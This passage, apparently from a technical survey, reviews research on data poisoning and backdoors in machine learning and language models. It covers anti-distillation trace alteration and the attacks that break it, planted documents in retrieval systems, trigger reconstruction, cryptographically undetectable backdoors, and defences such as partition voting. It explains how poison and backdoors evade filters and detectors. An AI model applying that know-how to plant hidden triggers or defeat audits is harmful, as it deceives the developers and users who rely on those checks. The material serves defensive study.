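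Other traces contain stray words or switch language in the middle of an English problem. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also reports traces with a correct final answer but incoherent reasoning. A test of the teacher's accuracy would count these as successes.

A filter that flags high-perplexity text can miss the loops, because repeated text is easy to predict. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Hartman and colleagues found that altered traces had 9% to 18% lower perplexity than the originals. A simple search for repetition works much better. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues deleted the repeated passages before training in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), and the student's accuracy rose significantly. The copier can do this without making extra queries or knowing which defence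 the company uses.

### Removing a few important sentences

Hartman and colleagues include the detector in the statement of the problem. The company should

choose altered traces D in B to maximise the smallest loss that any training method in F can achieve with D.

B contains the sets of traces that are hard enough to detect, such as those within a fixed KL divergence of the teacher's normal output. F contains everything the copier might do, including filtering. The problem resembles the nested optimisation in the section on small edits, but the company must prepare for many training methods instead of one.

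Their practical method only approximates a solution to this problem. The teacher writes the trace normally, and the method then deletes up to k sentences. It looks for "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning. It identifies them as the sentences that certain parts of the model keep attending to much later in the trace. It deletes expressions of doubt first, then plans and self-checks. It keeps the problem statement and the final answer, so the teacher's accuracy stays the same.

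The table gives results on MATH, a set of competition problems. The wording distance is 0 for identical text, and the last column is an LLM judge's rating out of 5.

| Defence | Teacher accuracy | Perplexity relative to original | Wording distance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 1.00 | 0 | 4.62 |
| Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.08 | 53.8% | 1.02 | 0.23 | 4.44 |
| Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.18 | 40.2% | 1.02 | 0.65 | 2.97 |
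| Deletion, k = 5 | 54.7% | 1.24 | 0.03 | 4.34 |
| Deletion, k = 10 | 54.7% | 1.46 | 0.13 | 4.05 |
| Deletion, k = 30 | 54.7% | 2.75 | 0.33 | 2.56 |

Which method is harder to detect depends on the detector. Deletion keeps more of the original wording but raises perplexity much more, because the text jumps where a sentence is missing. The copier can't measure the change in wording, because they don't have the original trace.

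Hartman and colleagues prove that the KL divergence caused by k deletions is at most km log(1/γ), where m is the number of earlier tokens that affect the next one and γ is the lowest probability the model gives any token. This bound is too loose to guarantee that the deletions go undetected. With k = 10, m = 100 and γ = 0.001, it is about 6,900, while a divergence of 10 can be enough for near-certain detection.

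The researchers also tested copiers who asked the teacher each question four times. The table shows the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter student on MATH.

| What the copier trains on | Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.11 | Deletion, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| The longest correct answer of four | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| An answer chosen to suit the defence, with repetition removed | 10.5% | 9.0% |

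Neither attack helped against deletion, while both recovered some of the accuracy lost to antidistillation sampling. But even with the best attack, the student trained on antidistillation traces did no better than the one trained on traces with deletions, so deletion may look robust partly because it does less harm to begin with. Deletion has the advantage of not lowering the teacher's accuracy, whereas antidistillation sampling cut the share of correct traces in this experiment from 56% to 36%. Deletion had no effect on students' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects.

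In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) rewrite the trace instead. They remove self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and put each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. A human reader can follow this order, but a student model that imitates it has to state a result before working it out. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter student fell from 54.2% to 46.9%. In a small survey, most participants found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. A copier could probably detect this defence by counting how often "Wait" appears, but would still have to put the reasoning back in order.

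### Training the alteration into the teacher

Dao and colleagues train the teacher to produce harmful traces, so it doesn't need a proxy while it writes. They add a small adapter that adjusts the teacher's scores for possible next tokens and leave the rest of the model unchanged. One training objective moves the adjusted distribution towards that of a proxy student that they have made slightly worse at imitating the teacher. The other keeps the adjusted distribution close to the teacher's original predictions. Both objectives consider only the most probable tokens, which helps prevent nonsensical output.

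These objectives often conflict. If g_u is the gradient that preserves usefulness and g_a is the gradient that hinders copying, each training step uses g_u + wg_a, with

w = max(0, κ − (g_u · g_a)/‖g_a‖²).

The fraction measures how far g_u already moves the adapter in the direction of g_a. The weight w makes up any shortfall from a chosen minimum κ, so preserving usefulness can't cancel the defence.

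Compared with no defence, the teacher takes 22% longer to write a batch of answers with the adapter and about three and a half times as long with antidistillation sampling. An LLM judge also rated the adapter's traces as more fluent. But when the researchers checked the logic of 50 traces from each method, only 36 from the adapter and 31 from antidistillation sampling were fully valid, a difference that could easily be chance. Customers who read the reasoning would therefore still find mistakes.

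The table shows student accuracy on GSM8K at similar levels of teacher accuracy. The last two columns show results when the copier discarded the 20% of traces with the highest perplexity before training.

| Teacher accuracy | Adapter | Antidistillation sampling | Adapter, filtered | Antidistillation sampling, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 55.5% | 61.0% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| About 84% | 50.8% | 55.7% | 54.0% | 56.7% |
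| About 79% | 47.3% | 50.4% | 51.8% | 50.0% |
| About 65% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 44.6% | 41.3% |

Without filtering, the adapter protects better than antidistillation sampling at every level. But the filter helps the copier more against the adapter. At the strongest setting, the copier gains 10 percentage points from filtering, compared with 3 against antidistillation sampling. More of the adapter's harm is evidently in high-perplexity traces, even though its traces read more fluently.

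### Reinforcement learning after copying

All these tests measured the student straight after distillation. A serious copier would probably continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) added this stage after antidistillation sampling. The sampling's low, mild and high settings reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its original value. The table gives the student's average accuracy on three sets of maths problems, before and after reinforcement learning.

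| Traces used for distillation | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% → 40.3% | 12.1% → 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% → 40.6% | 18.5% → 27.9% |
| Low | 34.9% → 40.8% | 17.1% → 22.3% |
| Mild | 30.7% → 41.3% | 14.0% → 21.4% |
| High | 13.1% → 34.3% | Not tested |

For Qwen, reinforcement learning erased the effect of low and mild poisoning. However, the Qwen model trained without distillation did almost as well as the one distilled from unaltered traces, so distillation had hardly any remaining benefit to protect. For Llama, distillation did help, and the effect of the poisoning lasted. Both poisoned students finished below the one that skipped distillation. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that this may come from learning from a worse teacher. Their evidence on antidistillation sampling therefore doesn't fully support their title.

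They have better evidence against summaries as a defence against distillation. Several companies return these in place of the full reasoning. They had a small model expand the summaries into full traces and trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama on the result. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.5% and 21.0% on the two harder problem sets, compared with 23.6% and 19.4% for a student trained on the original traces. Without distillation, the scores were 17.3% and 14.8%. This kind of reconstruction may work against any alteration that keeps the useful information, and removing that information also makes the answers worse for customers.

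*DistillGuard* (2026) suggests that copiers could also check answers with external solvers, or ask the same question repeatedly to find out which defence is in use. *The Distillation Game* (2026) argues that researchers should test defences against copiers who give more weight to the most useful traces.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) leaves the distribution of answers to each customer unchanged. A copier often spreads its queries over many accounts, and this method uses the same random numbers for similar questions from different accounts. Each answer is an ordinary draw from the model, so no test of one account's individual answers can detect the defence. But answers to similar questions are correlated across accounts, so the copier learns less from them than from the same number of independent answers. A copier who compared accounts might notice the resemblance, and the method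 offers no protection against someone who uses only one account.

### Poisoning a collection that a model searches

Poison can also change a model's outputs without any training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. If the recipe assistant searches a public recipe site, the prankster only has to post something that the search will find. The poison works from the moment the search returns it until somebody deletes it.

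Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Adversarial Decoding*, tested two filters on planted documents. The perplexity filter rejects text with a higher perplexity than 99% of real documents. The readability filter asks GPT-4o to rate readability and rejects the lowest scores, which would remove about 3% of real documents. The perplexity filter caught 40% of documents from BEAST, an earlier method that aims only for low perplexity, and the readability filter caught 82%. The researchers then generated documents that were both readable and easy for the search to find. The perplexity filter caught 13% of these, and the readability filter caught none.

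*Confundo* (2026) also describes natural-sounding planted text with low perplexity. In its experiments, paraphrasing both the question and the retrieved passages was the strongest defence.

Published detection rates for such attacks can depend on accidental features of the test data. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examined 21 evaluations of defences. In at least eight of them, the poisoned passages contained the target question word for word. Separately, 12 of the 21 reported no false-positive rate at the threshold in use. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the original attack's passages, the search still returned 93% of them, but the share missed by one published filter rose from 19% to 76%.

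A perplexity filter missed all the original passages, with or without the question, although its AUROC was above 0.7. It missed only 6% of the medical passages that Kumar and Sahaym generated from the same attack's template, so a test on those alone would have made the filter look excellent.

They also padded the poisoned medical passages with shuffled words until they were as long as clean ones. Their own filter still ranked most of the poison as more suspicious than clean text (AUROC 0.953), but almost all of the poison's scores dropped below the filter's fixed threshold, so it missed 98.6% of the poison, up from none before padding. Resetting the threshold to a false positive rate of 5% reduced the share missed to 32%.

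### Tokens in outputs and examples in training data

A company that protects its outputs has to alter more text than an attacker who plants a backdoor, because its poison has no trigger and every unaltered trace would weaken its effect. In the experiment by Hartman and colleagues, deleting up to ten sentences from each trace removed an average of 283 tokens, or 22% of the trace's length. Over 2,470 traces, that is about 700,000 tokens, compared with the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor.

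Altering every trace also makes the defence easier to detect in a large collection. A copier who knows what unaltered traces look like can add up the slight shifts across many traces, as with the wholly poisoned datasets in the previous section. But the copier can't fix the data by deleting the altered traces, because that would leave nothing to train on, whereas a developer who finds 250 poisoned documents can delete them and keep the rest of the corpus.

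Planted documents need the smallest budget. Kumar and Sahaym cite earlier work in which five passages per question gave a success rate above 90%, and later attacks that needed only one. In a collection of 2.68 million passages, five are about 0.0002%, close to the poisoned share of the largest corpus in the backdoor experiment. But each set of five affects only one question. The poisoned share of the whole collection also matters much less than the poisoned share of the search results, since if the model reads five passages before it answers, all five could be poison.

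## Finding or tolerating poison after the data checks fail

A developer whose filters missed the poison can still examine the trained model. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository can examine only the model.

### Judging the trained model

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, set out detection from the model alone as a game:

1. The defender trains one model on n clean images and m poisoned ones, and another on n + m clean images.
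2. A coin toss decides which of the two models goes to the detector, along with a small set of correctly labelled images.
3. The detector guesses whether the model is poisoned.

AUROC here compares models, not examples.

Lukas and Kerschbaum's detector improves on Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model give that label to any image. Clean models have such patterns too. On CIFAR-10, the search found one that resembled an aeroplane and made the model label any image as an aeroplane. Lukas and Kerschbaum therefore first fine-tune a copy of the model to try to remove any backdoor, then look for a pattern that works on the original but not the copy. The aeroplane pattern should work on both and so no longer cause a false alarm.

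The table gives results for a small patch as the trigger.

| Dataset | Labels on the poison | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wrong | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wrong | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wrong | 50 | 100% | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Correct | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet | Wrong | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | Wrong | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

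Detectability rises with the attack's success rate until the attack works almost every time, then levels off. Even an AUROC of 0.80 is modest, because under the bell-curve assumption used earlier it means catching about a third of poisoned models at an FPR of 5%. The clean-label attack, whose poison is less conspicuous in the data, needed 150 times as many images as the five-image attack and produced a model that was easier to detect.

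These figures describe one detector on image classifiers from 2023. On ImageNet, a trigger designed by optimisation succeeded 46% of the time, while the detector's AUROC was only 0.55.

### Reconstructing triggers in language models

A search for a backdoor trigger can adjust pixels gradually, but in text it has to swap whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recounts that gradient-guided searches in one contest recovered only about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as randomly sampled sentences did. A later method, which looks for phrases that capture an unusual amount of a model's attention, detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

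*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data or clean version of the model. Three gradient-based searches never found a planted trigger. They instead found strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

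A simpler method worked better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, whereas a real defender could test every single token but not every phrase.

Ranking first also means little if most of the candidate triggers work. In one model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label. To separate triggers from such tokens, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate weakens the link between the model's parameters and its normal behaviour, such as refusing. Planted triggers tended to weaken it more than other effective tokens did. The measure looks promising, but the paper gives a cut-off of 0.70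 in its methods and uses 0.80 in its results, so the measure needs a test with a cut-off fixed in advance.

Some backdoors have no exact trigger phrase. A model trained to respond to several names for one US politician also responded to other politicians' names, up to 97% of the time. Other models produced negative statements about a particular person whenever that person came up. A search over tokens could miss these backdoors, and an auditor questioning the model has to raise the right subject, as in the audits of Phantom Transfer.

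Khilar searches the weights without running the suspect model:

1. Subtract the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly this difference acts on the token in the early layers.
3. Repeat this for about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same model, and express the suspect's score for each token in standard deviations above their average.
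4. Report the token with the highest score.

The third step is essential because fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens regardless of the data. The raw scores of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. With this correction, the top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. The defender can then try phrases that contain that token.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it by adding the score to the training objective as a penalty. In tests of this attack, the top-ranked token was never part of the trigger, although the backdoor worked every time. The attack requires control of the training procedure, which someone who only supplies data doesn't have.

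### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Control over training can give an attacker a much stronger guarantee. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to sell applicants a small change to their application, such as to a few digits of the requested amount, that ensures approval.

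One construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company alters the model to approve any loan application in which certain digits form a valid signature of the rest, and to behave as before otherwise. Without the key, the bank cannot feasibly find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some signed applications doesn't help the bank sign a new one.

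This guarantee covers only a bank that tests the model by submitting applications, because a bank that can read the model's code may notice the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, but replaces the algorithm's random numbers with numbers that contain a hidden pattern. Distinguishing these from genuine random numbers is as hard as problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

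The limits in the section on statistical tests arise because the data contain too little evidence. Here the weights can contain the evidence, but finding it would take an impractical amount of computation.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved this second guarantee only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends it to pretrained image classifiers whose weights the attacker can edit. The attacker adds a faint signal to a few of the weights and covers it with random noise. Finding the signal is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a cloud of points is slightly stretched along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

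On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise. A defender who has the original weights can still see that somebody changed them, and could reject the model for that reason alone. Choudhary and colleagues also cite a construction for language models, but it relies on a cryptographic tool that is still impractical.

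None of these attackers poisons data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought a poisoning attack would probably be detectable, because methods such as spectral signatures find traces of it.

### Why poisoning cannot install a secret code

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related result about attackers who can influence training only through the labels of examples. Let V(x) be 1 if input x should trigger the backdoor and 0 if it should not. The proof is short:

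1. The attacker labels m inputs according to V, and the developer trains a model on them.
2. If the attack works, the model misbehaves on all but a share ε₁ of the triggering inputs and on at most a share ε₀ of the others.
3. Define h(x) as 1 if the model misbehaves on x and 0 if it does not. Then h disagrees with V on at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁, so training has learned V from m labelled examples.
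4. V affected the training only through the labels. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can therefore run the same training and obtain an equally accurate copy of the rule.

The defender can thus reconstruct a rule that is easy to learn, and poisoning cannot install one that is too hard to learn, such as a check for a valid signature. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read it if it appears in the input, and if it is in the weights, the model learned it from the labels.

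Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. A later experiment used published backdoors triggered by sentence structure, writing style or word statistics.

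The table gives each side's accuracy on new inputs, half of them triggers, after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing gives 50%.

| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so the experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning fails to learn the rule. Another algorithm could still learn it.

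The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor and inputs that don't. The recipe company could collect these only after customers complain, by separating the picnic questions that produce the nutmeg answer from questions that don't. If only one input in a million is a trigger, random testing will hardly ever find one.

Kaneko measured part of this burden with triggers that required between one and ten strings to appear together. A defender with correct labels needed about as many examples as the attacker. In a second test, the defender used PICCOLO, an existing method for reconstructing triggers, to propose inputs and then labelled them by running the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, it usually needed about three times as many examples, and with ten it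 mostly did not succeed within 10,000 examples. The search was also given the exact sentence that the backdoor would produce, which is an unusual advantage.

The proof also requires the poisoned training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work. It therefore doesn't cover the fluent poison by Xue and colleagues, whose training texts never contain the trigger. More generally, an attacker who optimises the inputs as well as their labels can pass on information in a way the theorem doesn't cover.

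### Outvoting the poison

A defender can also limit what poison can do without finding any of it. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, describe, does this by voting:

1. Use a fixed formula to assign each training example to one of k parts, according to its content.
2. Train a separate submodel on each part.
3. For a new input, let every submodel vote and return the most popular answer.

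Suppose 320 of 500 submodels label a photograph "cat", 120 label it "dog" and 60 give other answers. An inserted example goes into only one part of the training data, so it can affect only one submodel. At worst, that submodel changes its vote from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the lead of 200 by two. After 99 insertions, "cat" still wins by at least 221 to 219. The hundredth could produce a tie, so if ties go against "cat", the guarantee covers 99 insertions.

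The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like and whatever the trigger is. But altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the new version may fall into a different part. The 500 submodels therefore withstand only 49 altered examples. The guarantee also applies to each prediction separately. A vote of 260 to 240 is safe against only nine inserted examples, and even a unanimous vote against only 249.

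The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each submodel trains on so little data. On CIFAR-10, each of 500 submodels would get only 100 training images, or about ten per class. Training need not take more computation than usual, since each submodel trains on only a five-hundredth of the data. But inference takes much more, because every input has to go through all 500 submodels.

For a large language model, the loss would be severe. Splitting the largest corpus used by Souly and colleagues into 500 parts would give each submodel 520 million tokens. At their ratio of tokens to parameters, that is enough data for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. Withstanding their 250 poisoned documents with the same split of votes would take about 1,250 submodels, each even smaller. Majority voting also works better with a short list of labels than with free text, where two models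 seldom write the same answer.

Splitting the training data into more parts lowers accuracy less when the submodels learn more from less data. Wang and colleagues trained theirs with better data augmentation, which adds altered copies of each image to the training data. The submodels then reached the same accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of it on German traffic signs. Wang and colleagues could therefore split the data into more parts without losing accuracy, which doubled the number of poisoned examples the vote could withstand on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on the traffic signs.

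### The lethal dose

The Lethal Dose Conjecture proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, any defence with a training set of N examples can tolerate at most N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If that learner needs 100 clean examples to classify a photograph and the training set has 50,000, the limit by this estimate is on the order of 500 poisoned examples.

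The reason is that once N/n examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner can no longer count on a clean sample of the size it needs. Wang and colleagues support this with an argument about total variation distance, introduced in the section on statistical tests. Suppose two possible worlds call for different answers, and the distributions of their examples are a distance δ apart. A learner needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell which world it is in. An attacker who can add and remove examples can make a dataset from one world look exactly like a dataset from the other by replacing about δN of its examples. A smaller δ therefore raises the minimum number of examples the learner needs and lowers the number the attacker has to replace.

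Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified problems. In one, each input has its own unrelated label, which the learner can only memorise. With m possible inputs, the learner needs about m examples to have a good chance of seeing the one it will be tested on. The lethal dose is about N/m, the average number of clean examples of each input. If the recipe company had 30 clean picnic recipes, and no other recipe contained any information about picnics, a few dozen poisoned ones would defeat any defence.

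If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows how clean data are distributed and can delete examples as well as insert them. An attacker who can only post web pages may need more poison.

The lethal dose grows with the dataset, whereas Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough at every size. These results are compatible because the conjecture limits the best possible defence, and ordinary training on all the data includes no defence. Manoj and Blum (2021) had already proved a similar result for ordinary training in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They studied classifiers that fit their training data perfectly and have spare capacity, meaning that they can memorise labels for unusual inputs without changing their answers on normal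 ones. The number of poisoned examples that guarantees a working backdoor depends on the complexity of the classifier and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. Without spare capacity, this kind of backdoor is impossible.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to repair the model. Training on clean data removes some backdoors but not others (see the section on poison budgets). Lukas and Kerschbaum use a small set of trusted images to change the model's representations while keeping its predictions and parameters close to the original. With trusted sets equal to 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet, this cut the success rate of six attacks to 5% or less and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Backdoors planted with more poisoned images were harder to remove, so an attacker who uses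 little poison to avoid detection makes repair easier.

An attack designed to survive this repair still succeeded at least 35% of the time. The attacker split the trigger into pieces, put one piece in each poisoned image and showed the deployed model several pieces at once. When the repair used 1% of the data, it also failed against most attacks on CLIP, a larger model that links images and text.

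Results have been less consistent for language models. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which removes parts of a network, in the hope that a backdoor occupies fewer parts than general knowledge does. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a knowledge test. But when they removed 90% of a network, the success rate of backdoors that make answers negative rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge score fell to chance. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) continues the work on removing unknown backdoors from language models.

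Whether removal is possible without detection is also a theoretical question, and two results seem to give opposite answers. Manoj and Blum proved that, under certain assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors is equivalent to filtering the poison out of the training set:

- **A filter gives a robust classifier.** If an algorithm can remove enough of the poison and keep nearly all the clean data, the developer can train on what remains, using a method that demands the right answer under every possible trigger.
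- **A robust classifier gives a filter.** Such a classifier ignores the trigger and gives a poisoned example its true label. The label in the training set is wrong, so the contradiction helps to expose the example.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

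Their idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo some fixed number, as a clock adds hours, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, we pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, without identifying the inputs the program gets wrong.

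The same approach works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a linear function of its inputs. Suppose a model predicts baking times, and an attacker has planted a wrong time for one cake. The defender picks two random cakes that lie on a straight line with that cake in the space of possible inputs, and extrapolates from the model's predictions for those two, without ever querying the cake itself. If the predictions are 56 minutes at a distance of 8 from the cake and 60 minutes at a distance of 10, the estimate for the cake is 40 minutes. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. Each random cake is individually a typical input, so an attacker can't spoil most of the predictions without making the model visibly inaccurate.

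Small errors grow when the defender extends the line. If the two predictions had been 57 and 59 minutes, each a minute off, the answer would have been 49. In the basic version, the error can grow in proportion to the number of input variables. But the method needs no new labelled data, and the number of questions doesn't increase with the number of variables.

The two results are compatible because their defenders work under different conditions. Manoj and Blum's defender has the training set, in which every poisoned example has the trigger and a wrong label. The defender also knows which kinds of trigger are possible, and some classifier of the type being trained would label every clean example correctly. Under these conditions, the defender can use a robust classifier to reveal the poison because the training set contains the triggered examples.

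The defender in the work by Goldwasser and colleagues has only a finished model, and the triggering inputs may be so rare that nobody without the key could find one. Even a perfectly repaired copy would not expose the backdoor, since the defender wouldn't know which inputs to compare the two models on. The defense requires no knowledge of the trigger, but the model must be accurate on average, which a modest number of labelled examples can confirm. The true answers must also follow a known simple form, such as a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a shallow decision tree, and the attacker must have no control over them. Nobody has identified a comparable form for the right answers to questions put to a chatbot, so these proofs do not yet apply to language models.
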